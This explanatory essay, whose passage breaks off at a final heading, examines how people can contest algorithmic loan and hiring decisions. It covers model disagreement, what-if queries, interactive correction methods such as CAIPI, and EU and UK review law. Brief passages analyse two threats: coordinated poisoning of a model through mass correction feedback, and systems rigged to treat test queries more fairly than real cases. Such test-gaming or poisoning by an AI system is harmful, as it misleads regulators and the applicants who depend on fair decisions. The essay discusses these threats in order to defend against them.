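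The CFPB blames abuse of the complaint system for much of the growth in complaints, and a spokesperson mentioned bots and credit-repair firms. It also notes that the bureaus closed more complaints with relief in 2025 than the 1.3 million they closed that way in 2024. The rate of relief could still fall because the number of complaints more than doubled. These figures don't show how many of the unsuccessful complaints were justified, but the accuracy of credit files is unlikely to have changed as quickly as the rate of relief did. Equifax, the third bureau, did not cut back in 2025 as the others did, and Sichelman thinks this is probably because it had recently signed an agreement with the regulator to fix its procedures. This suggests that even the simplest kind of challenge depends on someone making the record-keeper investigate properly.

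### When equally good models disagree

People can also challenge a decision on the ground of predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models. It arises because developers make many choices that the data do not settle. Some of these choices rest on knowledge of the subject, others follow convention, and some, such as the random numbers used to start training, are arbitrary.

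Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are wrong. At least 35 percent are wrong either way. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general result as a lower bound:

probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

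Here the bound is 0.35. It cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the models split evenly. The result assumes that her data are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the models the lender could have trained.

The 35 percent bound applies to the probability that a randomly drawn model gets her case wrong, before anyone knows whether that model approves or refuses her. It is not the probability that the lender was wrong to refuse her. Once the lender's model has refused her, the refusal may well be correct and the 35 models that approve her mistaken. The lender could also point out that 65 of the 100 models refuse her. The split is a good reason to re-examine her case, but it doesn't establish that she should get the loan. If all 100 models refused her, the bound would be zero, but the lender could still be wrong, because the models could all have learned the same mistake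 from the same data.

The best argument for treating a split as a ground for challenge is that the refusal may be arbitrary. If a different random number would have got her the loan, the lender cannot fully explain the refusal by pointing to facts about her. Models can split because all their estimates are close to the cut-off, or because the estimates are far apart and there is little data on people like her. In both cases, further evidence could be especially useful.

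Telling the applicant how many models produced each decision would reveal nothing about their weights, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. A more serious objection is that the lender would have to train many models and check each for accuracy and fairness. A lender could also avoid disagreement among the models by training 100 nearly identical ones. Freiesleben and colleagues would require the lender to sample at random from all the plausible, high-performing models without looking at the applicant's features, but somebody would have to check that it did.

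### When the model has no field for the relevant fact

If the applicant did miss the payment, but only because she was in hospital, there is no error to correct. A what-if query will not help her either, because the formula has no field for hospital stays. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like this overruling evidence if considering it would reverse the decision. A reviewer might conclude that a payment missed in hospital predicts only a third as much trouble as an ordinary missed payment. The missed payment would then take away one point instead of three, and her score would be 4, which is enough.

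They justify this ground by appealing to the principle of total evidence, set out by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, which requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that, if predictions are perfect, using additional features does not lead to more wrong decisions. As a claim about the number of errors, this holds in general only if the cut-off is 50 percent.

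Suppose a lender approves applicants only if their estimated chance of repaying is at least 80 percent, and 82 of its 100 applicants will repay. If it knows nothing else, it approves everyone and makes 18 mistakes. Then it learns a fact that divides the applicants into two groups of 50. In the first group, 43 people (86 percent) will repay, and in the second, 39 (78 percent) will. The lender now refuses everyone in the second group, including the 39 who would have repaid. It still approves everyone in the first group, including seven who will default, so it makes 46 mistakes in all.

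The new evidence still leaves the lender better off if its cut-off reflects its costs. A cut-off of 80 percent makes sense when a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower. On that scale, the cost of the lender's mistakes falls from 72 to 67, but applicants bear most of the additional mistakes.

In practice, the lender will have no statistics on borrowers who missed a payment while in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the applicant will have to explain why her hospital stay matters, and that the result will often be a negotiation. She will also choose which facts to submit, so the reviewer will see the evidence most favourable to her rather than all the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues think deployers should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

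In computational argumentation, a program formally represents the arguments on each side of such an exchange and tracks which ones defeat which. The missed payment is an argument for refusal, and the hospital stay defeats it. If the lender replies that she had set up automatic payments and the account was empty, that reply defeats the hospital argument, and the refusal stands unless she can answer. Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate, from 2021, applies a related idea to automated decisions by producing evidence for and against a decision under stated norms. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it needs a complete logical statement of those norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. A lender could rarely provide either for circumstances it never thought to record.

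### A limited number of what-if questions

What-if access can help people check the file for errors, and it can also reveal counterfactuals that a deployer might leave out because they are embarrassing. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant whom a model would have accepted if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change will tell him about the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, and they would let people test a limited number of their own what-if questions on the model.

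Choosing the questions can be difficult. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a man of colour, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, she would have to test features both separately and in combination. With one alternative for each feature, that means 31 tests for five features and 1,023 for ten. People may also not know which facts about themselves are relevant. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows all her own habits but not which one is causing her headaches. They suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge could help people choose their questions. This would make the process more useful but no longer cheap.

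Stewart proposes giving decision subjects 30 days to ask for access and allowing them up to 50 queries. The deployer would have to run the queries on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the decision subject. In the main example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She can then appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference.

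Such a result shows that the decision was wrong only if the change ought to have made no difference. Maria also replaces two older software technologies on her CV with two newer ones, and her score rises to 0.69. Stewart treats this as a change of terminology, but the newer technologies require different skills, which an employer may have good reason to want. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes ought to make no difference, and leaves those disputes to an adjudicator.

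Deployers worry that people will use the queries to copy the model. The lender's formula would be easy to copy. The applicant knows that she scored 2. She asks what she would score with €10,000 more income, with no missed payment, or with no debt, and the answers are 4, 5 and 3. The differences from her original score give her the three weights, and therefore the whole formula. Stewart argues that 50 queries could cover less than 1 percent of the possibilities in a typical system. That is reassuring for complicated models, but 50 queries would be enough to copy a simple weighted sum with up to 49 features.

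The lender could reduce the risk by answering only "approve" or "refuse", which is all the applicant needs to learn whether a correction would get her the loan. Courts now weigh trade secrets against the right to an explanation, and these answers would reveal much less than the model itself would.

Gaming is less of a problem for contestation than for advice. A what-if query does not change the applicant's file, and the lender has to reverse its decision only if she proves the facts are different. She could still use what she learns to manipulate her next application, and Huang and Grote note that privileged people find this easiest. Stewart replies that American civil rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending paired applicants who differ in a characteristic such as race, and that this never led to widespread gaming. For fraud detection, where people would query the system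 to evade it, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives, and only after a delay.

A company that deploys a system could also cheat by programming it to recognise test queries and treat them more fairly than real applications, much as some carmakers programmed cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Stewart's remedies include unannounced tests by regulators and logs that show whether the system processes test queries differently.

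### Five points at which a challenge can fail

Even someone with good evidence can lose for other reasons. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail:

1. The person does not know why the deployer made the decision.
2. She has an explanation but cannot check it or gather evidence against it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. An appeal exists, but it has no clear standards for success.
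5. She wins, but nobody corrects the decision or the record.

Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on the lack of explanations, and uses 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 to argue that access to evidence deserves more attention. The cases come from 19 countries and cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment or injunction for the people affected, a regulatory finding against the deployer, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

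| Access to evidence | Successes among resolved cases | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 of 51 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 of 58 | 30 |
| Full or partial | 101 of 109 (93%) | 31 |
| None | 1 of 11 (9%) | 17 |

The only success without access concerned Californian benefit claimants whom an anti-fraud system had locked out. They won through public outcry and pressure from legislators. All six failures with full access involved online platforms. An American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so evidence is of little use in claims that the law bars.

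Stewart also compared the cases by the quality of the explanation people received. With access to evidence, the success rate was 94 percent both for people with detailed explanations and for people with none. All four cases with detailed explanations but no access to evidence failed.

These numbers do not show that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants may drop a case once the evidence goes against them. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, so access to evidence could be a sign of a strong case rather than the reason it succeeds. Stewart acknowledges all this and makes no causal claim.

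The coding is another weakness. Stewart alone classified the access and outcome in every case. When Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later, 47 of the access ratings and 48 of the outcome ratings were the same, but this doesn't show whether another person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the number of resolved cases without access, giving both 11 and 13.

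Some of the successes have little to do with an individual challenging a decision. Amazon abandoned its own hiring tool after an internal audit, and Uber and Lyft agreed to a $328 million settlement over wage theft. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a refused borrower would fare with 50 queries and an appeal form.

Stewart's argument for a right to evidence rests on fairness. A challenge should fail because the evidence is against it, not because only the deployer could see the evidence. This is a good argument for access even if most people who get access find that the decision was correct.

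## The view that people should be able to correct the model

The case for letting people correct the model is that one person's objection could then help everyone with the same problem. Suppose the applicant shows that the lender's formula puts too much weight on a single missed payment, and the lender gives her the loan but leaves the formula unchanged. The next applicant with the same income, debt and missed payment will also score 2, and he won't get a loan unless he challenges the refusal and proves the same thing.

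Outsiders may also notice faults that the lender's own tests miss. Developers usually measure accuracy on data collected in the same way as the training data, so a misleading pattern in both will make the model look better than it is. Somebody who knows the subject may spot the pattern in an explanation of the model's decisions.

### A record, a decision or a model

When the applicant asks for a correction, the lender could change her record, its decision about her, or the formula.

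| What the lender corrects | Example | Her score | Effect on other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | It removes her namesake's missed payment | 5 | None |
| The decision | It approves her because she was in hospital | 2 | None |
| The model | It cuts the weight on missed payments from 3 to 1 | 4 | Everyone with a missed payment scores higher |

Choosing the wrong one can do harm. If the missed payment belongs to her namesake, the formula may be fine, and changing it could make it worse. An override can also affect the model by accident. Suppose the lender approves her because of her hospital stay, she repays, and the lender adds her to its training data. The data have no field for hospital stays, so she will appear there as an ordinary borrower who missed a payment and repaid anyway. With enough cases like hers, the next model will learn to give missed payments less weight for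 everyone.

### Explaining a correction back to the system

The simplest way to correct a model is to give it the right answer for a case and retrain it. But the right answer alone doesn't show what was wrong with the reasoning. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose email program sorts her messages into folders. Her colleague Bob writes to her about both hockey and work. If she moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, she has to hope that the program learns from the topic and not from Bob's name.

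In explanatory debugging, the program shows its reasons and the user corrects them. Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages by whether they are about hockey or baseball. It displays the words it uses, with bars showing how strongly each word suggests either sport. Users can add words, remove them, or drag the bars up and down.

The program estimates the probability of seeing a word in a hockey message like this:

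(F + p) / (total of F and p for all words)

F is the number of times the word has appeared in messages labelled as hockey. The term p, normally 1, keeps the probability above zero for words that have not appeared yet. When a user drags a bar up, the program raises p, as if it had seen the word more often. If a word has appeared four times, raising p from 1 to 6 roughly doubles its probability, as long as the total is large. The program also adjusts p as new messages arrive, so that they don't gradually outweigh the user's correction.

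Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program started with ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty of them could see and correct its reasons, while the other 37 could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when most of the messages the program puts in a folder belong there and it finds most of the messages that belong there. People who could correct the reasons averaged 0.85, against 0.77 for the others, although they labelled fewer messages (47 each, compared with 182).

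The result reversed when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages. The classifiers of people who had only labelled messages then scored 0.94, against 0.87 for those of people who had corrected reasons. Corrections to reasons therefore seem most useful when there are few examples to learn from. A lender might have few examples of borrowers who missed a payment while in hospital, even though it has plenty of data on missed payments in general.

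A more basic difference is that Alice decides what belongs in her folders, so her corrections are right by definition, whereas a loan applicant may be wrong about what predicts repayment. The lender has no reason to accept a correction just because the applicant made it.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A model can give right answers for reasons that will fail later. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients had done better in the past because hospitals gave them better care, so using the model to decide who got care would have been dangerous.

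Their method lets an expert mark features that should not matter in a particular case, and then trains the model to rely on them less. Training a model means adjusting its internal weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss is the sum of three terms:

- Right answers: −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ
- Right reasons: λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²
- Small weights: λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

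The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For each case n and possible answer k, yₙₖ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that answer. A case adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90 percent, and about 2.3 if the probability is only 10 percent.

The second term contains the expert's corrections. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked feature j as irrelevant in case n, and 0 if not. The derivative next to it measures how much the model's output would change if that feature changed slightly. Only marked features add to the term, and they add more when the model responds to them more strongly. The third term discourages large internal weights θ, a common precaution against fitting quirks in the data.

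The number λ₁ sets how much wrong reasons count compared with wrong answers. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing it so that the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too large, the model learns to avoid the marked features but does no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues penalise the model for using marked features, instead of deleting those features, because the expert's marks may be imprecise.

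Researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The ordinary model got 99.6 percent of the training pictures right but only 55 percent of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same as for pictures without squares.

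For cases where nobody knows in advance which reasons are wrong, Ross and colleagues also trained a series of models, penalising each for relying on the features that the earlier ones had used most. An expert could then choose the model with the most sensible reasons. On the digits, the second model in the series recovered the lost accuracy without any marks. A lender with several equally accurate models could use this approach to show reviewers how the models' reasons differ, instead of just counting how many would approve an applicant.

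### Turning a correction into new examples

Ross and colleagues' penalty requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. CAIPI, a method from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, works with any model because it turns corrections into ordinary training examples. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a case, usually one that the model is unsure about.
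2. Predict the answer.
3. Explain the prediction, using LIME to pick out the features that mattered most.
4. Show the user the case, the prediction and the explanation, and take any corrections.
5. Make counterexamples, which are copies of the case with the wrongly used features changed and the answer kept the same.
6. Add the case and the copies to the training data, and retrain the model.

This kind of training, called explanatory interactive learning, ends when the model is good enough or the user runs out of time.

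At the fourth step, the user has nothing to correct if both the answer and the reasons are right. If the answer is wrong, she supplies the right one and does not need to correct the reasons. If the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, she marks the features that should not have affected the answer.

Suppose a lender's model rightly approves a reliable borrower, but partly because he applied on a Tuesday. The user marks the day as irrelevant. CAIPI might make three copies of his application, dated Monday, Thursday and Saturday, and label them all "approve". After enough corrections like this, the day no longer helps distinguish good borrowers from bad ones in the training data, so the retrained model should rely on it less.

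Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Without corrections, the model got 48 percent of the test pictures right. One counterexample for every training picture raised this to 82 percent, and three or more raised it to about 85 percent. But the corrections came from a simulated user who never made a mistake or missed a wrong reason.

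Even perfect feedback may not be enough if the model cannot represent the correction. In another test, Teso and Kersting used small coloured pictures that two rules could classify equally well, and gave corrections that favoured one rule. A model designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule, but one that spread its weight over many features hardly changed. The lender's formula is similarly limited because it has only one weight for missed payments, so it cannot learn that a first missed payment matters less than a second.

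### Diseased leaves

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues used these methods on a real scientific problem. They trained a neural network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from ones infected with a fungus, using images that record many more wavelengths than the eye can see. The network was 99 percent accurate, which was suspicious because only about half the infected samples had visible symptoms.

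The explanations showed that the network was relying on the nutrient jelly under a leaf when it classified the leaf as infected. The jelly under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the network could get the right answer without using the leaf itself. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, and the researchers retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty.

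After the correction, accuracy on the original images fell to 95 percent. To test the networks without the shortcut, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with average values. With averages from whole images, the original network scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82 percent. With averages from the background areas, the scores were 81 and 87 percent. Judged only on the original images, the corrected network would have seemed worse.

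The correction worked less well in some tests. With ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the researchers could not get the network to ignore the background completely. In a test on everyday photographs, a network had learned to recognise horses by a caption in the corner. The correction stopped it from using the caption, but overall accuracy fell from 78 to 73 percent. Some of that drop probably came from losing the shortcut, but the researchers did not test the networks on photographs without captions to find out.

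### Corrections in ordinary language

Marking features as irrelevant doesn't help an applicant who complains that the model left something out. Language models let people state corrections in ordinary words, such as "Don't count a payment that someone missed while in hospital." If the lender's system used a language model to read applications, the lender could add this sentence to the system's standing instructions, or store it and retrieve it for similar cases. Neither method changes the model, so the lender could easily withdraw a bad correction. The lender could also use the sentence to create new training examples and retrain the model, which would be harder to undo.

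Another option is to let people correct the concepts a model uses. Some models first estimate things that people can understand, such as whether a borrower's trouble was temporary, and then use those estimates to decide. An applicant could correct her own record by showing that the system misjudged her situation. The lender's developers could also correct the model for everyone by changing how much temporary trouble counts.

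People can improve even a simple system more by explaining why it was wrong than by only marking it wrong. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to review 20 emails about hockey and baseball for a classifier that was 76.5 percent accurate. The researchers later added people's labels to the training data, which raised accuracy to 83.6 percent on average. When they instead used the three words that people had named as most important in each email, accuracy rose to 86.2 percent.

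That classifier only counted words, so the researchers could raise or lower a word's weight. With a language model, it is harder to know which cases a written correction will affect. The lender would need to check that the hospital rule also applies to someone who wrote "I was having surgery", but not to someone who missed a payment while working as a nurse.

### How people react to giving feedback

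Even if corrections improve a model, people may dislike making them or come to trust the system less. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied what happens when people can adjust a model's forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 participants predicted how well 20 students had done on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, some could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and others could change ten of the forecasts freely.

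People were much more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their own forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the adjustment they could make mattered little, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. Their adjustments changed individual forecasts but not the model itself, so the experiments are better evidence about overriding decisions than about correcting models.

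Smith-Renner and colleagues tested explanations and feedback together in two experiments with 180 people each. With the weaker of two classifiers, people who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted the classifier less, probably because the explanations exposed its mistakes. People who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. The two effects added up, so explanations without feedback were the worst combination, but the experiment did not show that explanations do more harm when people cannot give feedback. With the other classifier, which was 94.4 percent accurate, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration.

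Giving feedback can also lower trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every face. Some participants redrew the boxes when the system was wrong, and believed it was learning from them. The others only said whether it was right. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent during the experiment. This may be because fixing mistakes makes them easier to remember. But the effects were small, explaining less than 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

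A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), weakens this finding. It added new participants to part of the earlier data and separately varied whether people redrew boxes and whether they believed the system was learning. The paper's summary reports that corrections lowered trust, but in this analysis neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly. People who redrew boxes did think the system had become worse.

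In two further experiments, 144 and 94 people reviewed a system that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants could change the system's list of the five most important words. This had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing important words feels like sharing an opinion, whereas redrawing a box feels like correcting a mistake. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

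In both textbook experiments, people thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80 percent and it learned nothing from their feedback. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 53 percent of the people who gave no feedback also wrongly expected the classifier to get an email right that it had previously got wrong.

A deployer could therefore make people happier with a feedback form that does nothing, and those people might believe it works. Their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether they can correct the model. The deployer would have to show them what their feedback changed, for example by running their case on the old and new versions of the model.

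### When people disagree about the correction

One applicant may say that a missed payment should not count, while another, who went without holidays to pay on time, may say that it should count for more. Kulesza and colleagues recommend that a system always honour its user's feedback. That makes sense for Alice's email, but it doesn't help a lender choose between these two applicants. A vote would not settle the disagreement either, because most applicants could be wrong about what predicts repayment.

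The lender could test the correction on past loans. If borrowers with one missed payment repaid almost as often as those with none, the first applicant is right about the weight. But the test may fail when the past cases contain the same fault as the model. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma really did do better, so a doctor who said asthma was dangerous would have seemed wrong. Ross and colleagues warn that accuracy on such data is a poor guide to whether a correction works. The developers need data from different conditions, such as the leaf images with new backgrounds. A lender could get such data by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and seeing whether they repay.

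No test will settle a disagreement about fairness. If the first applicant's real objection is that the rule is unjust, CAIPI would still treat it as a claim that the feature is irrelevant. If the lender agrees with her, it should change the rule openly and accept that its predictions may get worse.

### When the correction harms someone else

A correction that is right for one person can produce mistakes about others. Suppose the lender cuts the weight on missed payments from 3 to 1 because the applicant complained. Ben earns €40,000, has no debt and has missed three payments. Carla earns €30,000, owes €20,000 and has never missed one.

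| Person | Original score | Every missed payment costs 1 | The first costs 1, later ones cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The simple correction gets the applicant her loan, but it also raises Ben's score from well below the cut-off to above it, although her complaint was about a single missed payment. If the lender has money for only a fixed number of loans, it may have to raise the cut-off to 5. Carla and the applicant who asked for the correction would then both lose their loans. The more precise correction in the last column avoids this, but the lender has to change the form of the formula as well as its weights.

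Before using a corrected model, the lender should therefore check whose decisions would change and whether the changes make sense. It should also keep the old version so that it can undo the correction, as users of EluciDebug can. Past applicants who were denied a loan because of the old weight may need new decisions. People still following advice based on the old model will need the same kind of promise that protects them when the model is updated for any other reason.

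### Self-serving and malicious feedback

Alice gains nothing by giving her own email program false feedback, but an applicant who is refused a loan has an obvious reason to say that her missed payments are irrelevant, and she may sincerely believe it. If the lender learned only from complaints, it would hear a lot about features that lower scores and little about features that wrongly raise them. People who appeal are unrepresentative in other ways too.

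Organised groups could do more damage. For every feature that a user marks, CAIPI adds several copies of the record to the training data. If it makes five copies per feature, an applicant who marks four features adds 20 records. Five hundred such applicants acting together could add 10,000, which might be as many as the lender has from real loans. Deliberately corrupting a model through its training data is called poisoning. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest and accurate feedback, and call for research on the effects of wrong corrections and attacks.

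Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to counterexamples from non-experts. This would limit the damage, but it would also give decision subjects less influence than the lender's own staff. It would be fairer to judge each correction by the evidence for it. An applicant with good evidence that the formula misjudges people like her should be able to change it, even if nobody else has complained. Identical complaints without evidence should only prompt the lender to investigate, however many there are.

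### Experts and decision subjects

The people who corrected models in these studies were sorting email, checking photographs or studying plants. None of them was the subject of the model's decisions, and most saw many cases. Participants who could correct EluciDebug's reasons viewed 151 messages on average, so they could notice patterns and see whether their changes helped, whereas a loan applicant sees only her own refusal. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, switching a model from one rule to another required marks on about 1,000 pictures, or at least 50 when every round of training included some marked pictures.

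CAIPI is also least helpful in the cases that decision subjects care about most. Its main innovation addresses answers that are right for the wrong reasons, but an applicant who gets the loan she deserves has no reason to complain about the model's reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the user has to supply the right one. A plant biologist can do this because she knows which leaves she infected, but when an applicant is refused a loan, neither she nor the lender knows whether she would have repaid it.

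Decision subjects can still contribute to corrections without editing the model. An applicant can report that the formula treats one missed payment too harshly and explain what happened in her case. The lender's developers can then look for similar borrowers, test a change and check its effect on people like Ben and Carla. But she can't make them investigate, and if they do, it may take months. Meanwhile, she needs someone at the lender who can look at her hospital records and approve the loan.

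## The view that a person with authority must review the decision

Supporters of human review think that anyone who receives a serious adverse decision should be able to demand that a person reconsider it, whatever explanation or advice the deployer has already given.

### What a person can add

The most familiar argument for this view is that a reviewer can consider information that the model does not take as input, such as a loan applicant's hospital discharge letter.

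This argument is weaker than it used to be, because a language model can also read a discharge letter and ask sensible questions about it. A lender could therefore automate the appeal as well as the refusal. But supporters of human review have other arguments that would apply even if software judged appeals as well as any employee.

One argument for human review is that a particular person should examine the case and take responsibility for the result, even though a company is also liable for its software. A manager or a judge can ask an employee why she upheld a refusal, and her employer can discipline her if she never read the file. When the European Commission drafted the 1995 directive's rule on automated decisions, its officials had a related worry that a computer's result would seem so objective that staff would rely on it too heavily and give up their own responsibility.

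Another reason for this view is that the deployer owes the decision subject a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop people's welfare payments without first hearing their side. Recipients had to be able to present their case in person to an impartial official who had not made the original decision, and that official had to give reasons and cite the supporting evidence. The US Constitution imposes this duty only on governments. But losing a job can matter as much as losing a welfare payment, and on this view anyone who faces such a loss should have a chance to persuade somebody, even if the decision stays the same.

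Critics object that human review is expensive and inconsistent. One reviewer might excuse a payment missed in hospital and another might not. People who write good letters would also have an advantage. The formula avoids these problems, but only by giving the same penalty to someone who was in hospital and someone who forgot to pay. Requiring reviewers to give written reasons reduces the inconsistency, because the lender can check whether they treat similar cases alike.

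A reviewer who approves whatever the system produces may be worse than no reviewer, because the applicant will think someone has considered her case. Researchers have studied how often reviewers catch errors, but legislators have mostly tried to prevent token reviews by defining who the reviewer must be and what they must do.

### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

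Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define human intervention. European data protection regulators partly clarified the term in guidelines they completed in 2018. Under these, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person provides. The regulators warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the system's output.

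The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency would not reveal the weights and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

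The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee issue the refusal after seeing the score. But if the invented lender had bought its applicant's score of 2 from an agency, under the ruling she could ask the agency for human review, and the agency's reviewer could change only the score. She would still need the lender to approve the loan.

The court also settled the long dispute about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency might comply by explaining how far different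 data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make trade secrecy prevail in every case. This is a sensible compromise, although an applicant may have to wait for that decision before she can prepare a challenge.

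The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22 in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws published in November 2025. The draft would replace the restriction with a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the change would affect whether a lender can automate decisions more than what it owes applicants it refuses.

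### Explanation without review in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has further rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

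Human oversight in this sense is a duty to supervise a system, and an individual cannot use Article 14 to have her case reopened. Article 86 does entitle her to an explanation if a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects her. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final decision. She might therefore be entitled to an explanation under the AI Act but not to human review under the GDPR.

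These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, as part of the omnibus package, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the main duties for systems such as credit scoring until December 2027. The Commission's original proposal moved the dates for the chapter that contains Article 14 but not for Article 86. However, Article 86 covers only systems that the delayed chapter classifies as high-risk, so people could disagree about when the right to an explanation begins.

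### Britain and platform workers

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these would cover a British lender that had software alone assess the applicant's discharge letter.

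The new articles count a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. This is clearer than Article 22, under which a company could argue that any human involvement was enough. But the articles don't list what the person must have done, and they leave ministers to add detail through regulations.

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers are entitled to an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, from a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. If a platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform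 must give a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The directive also protects the staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal for overriding them. This matters because a reviewer with the formal power to reverse decisions may worry about the consequences of using it often. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

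### California lets businesses choose

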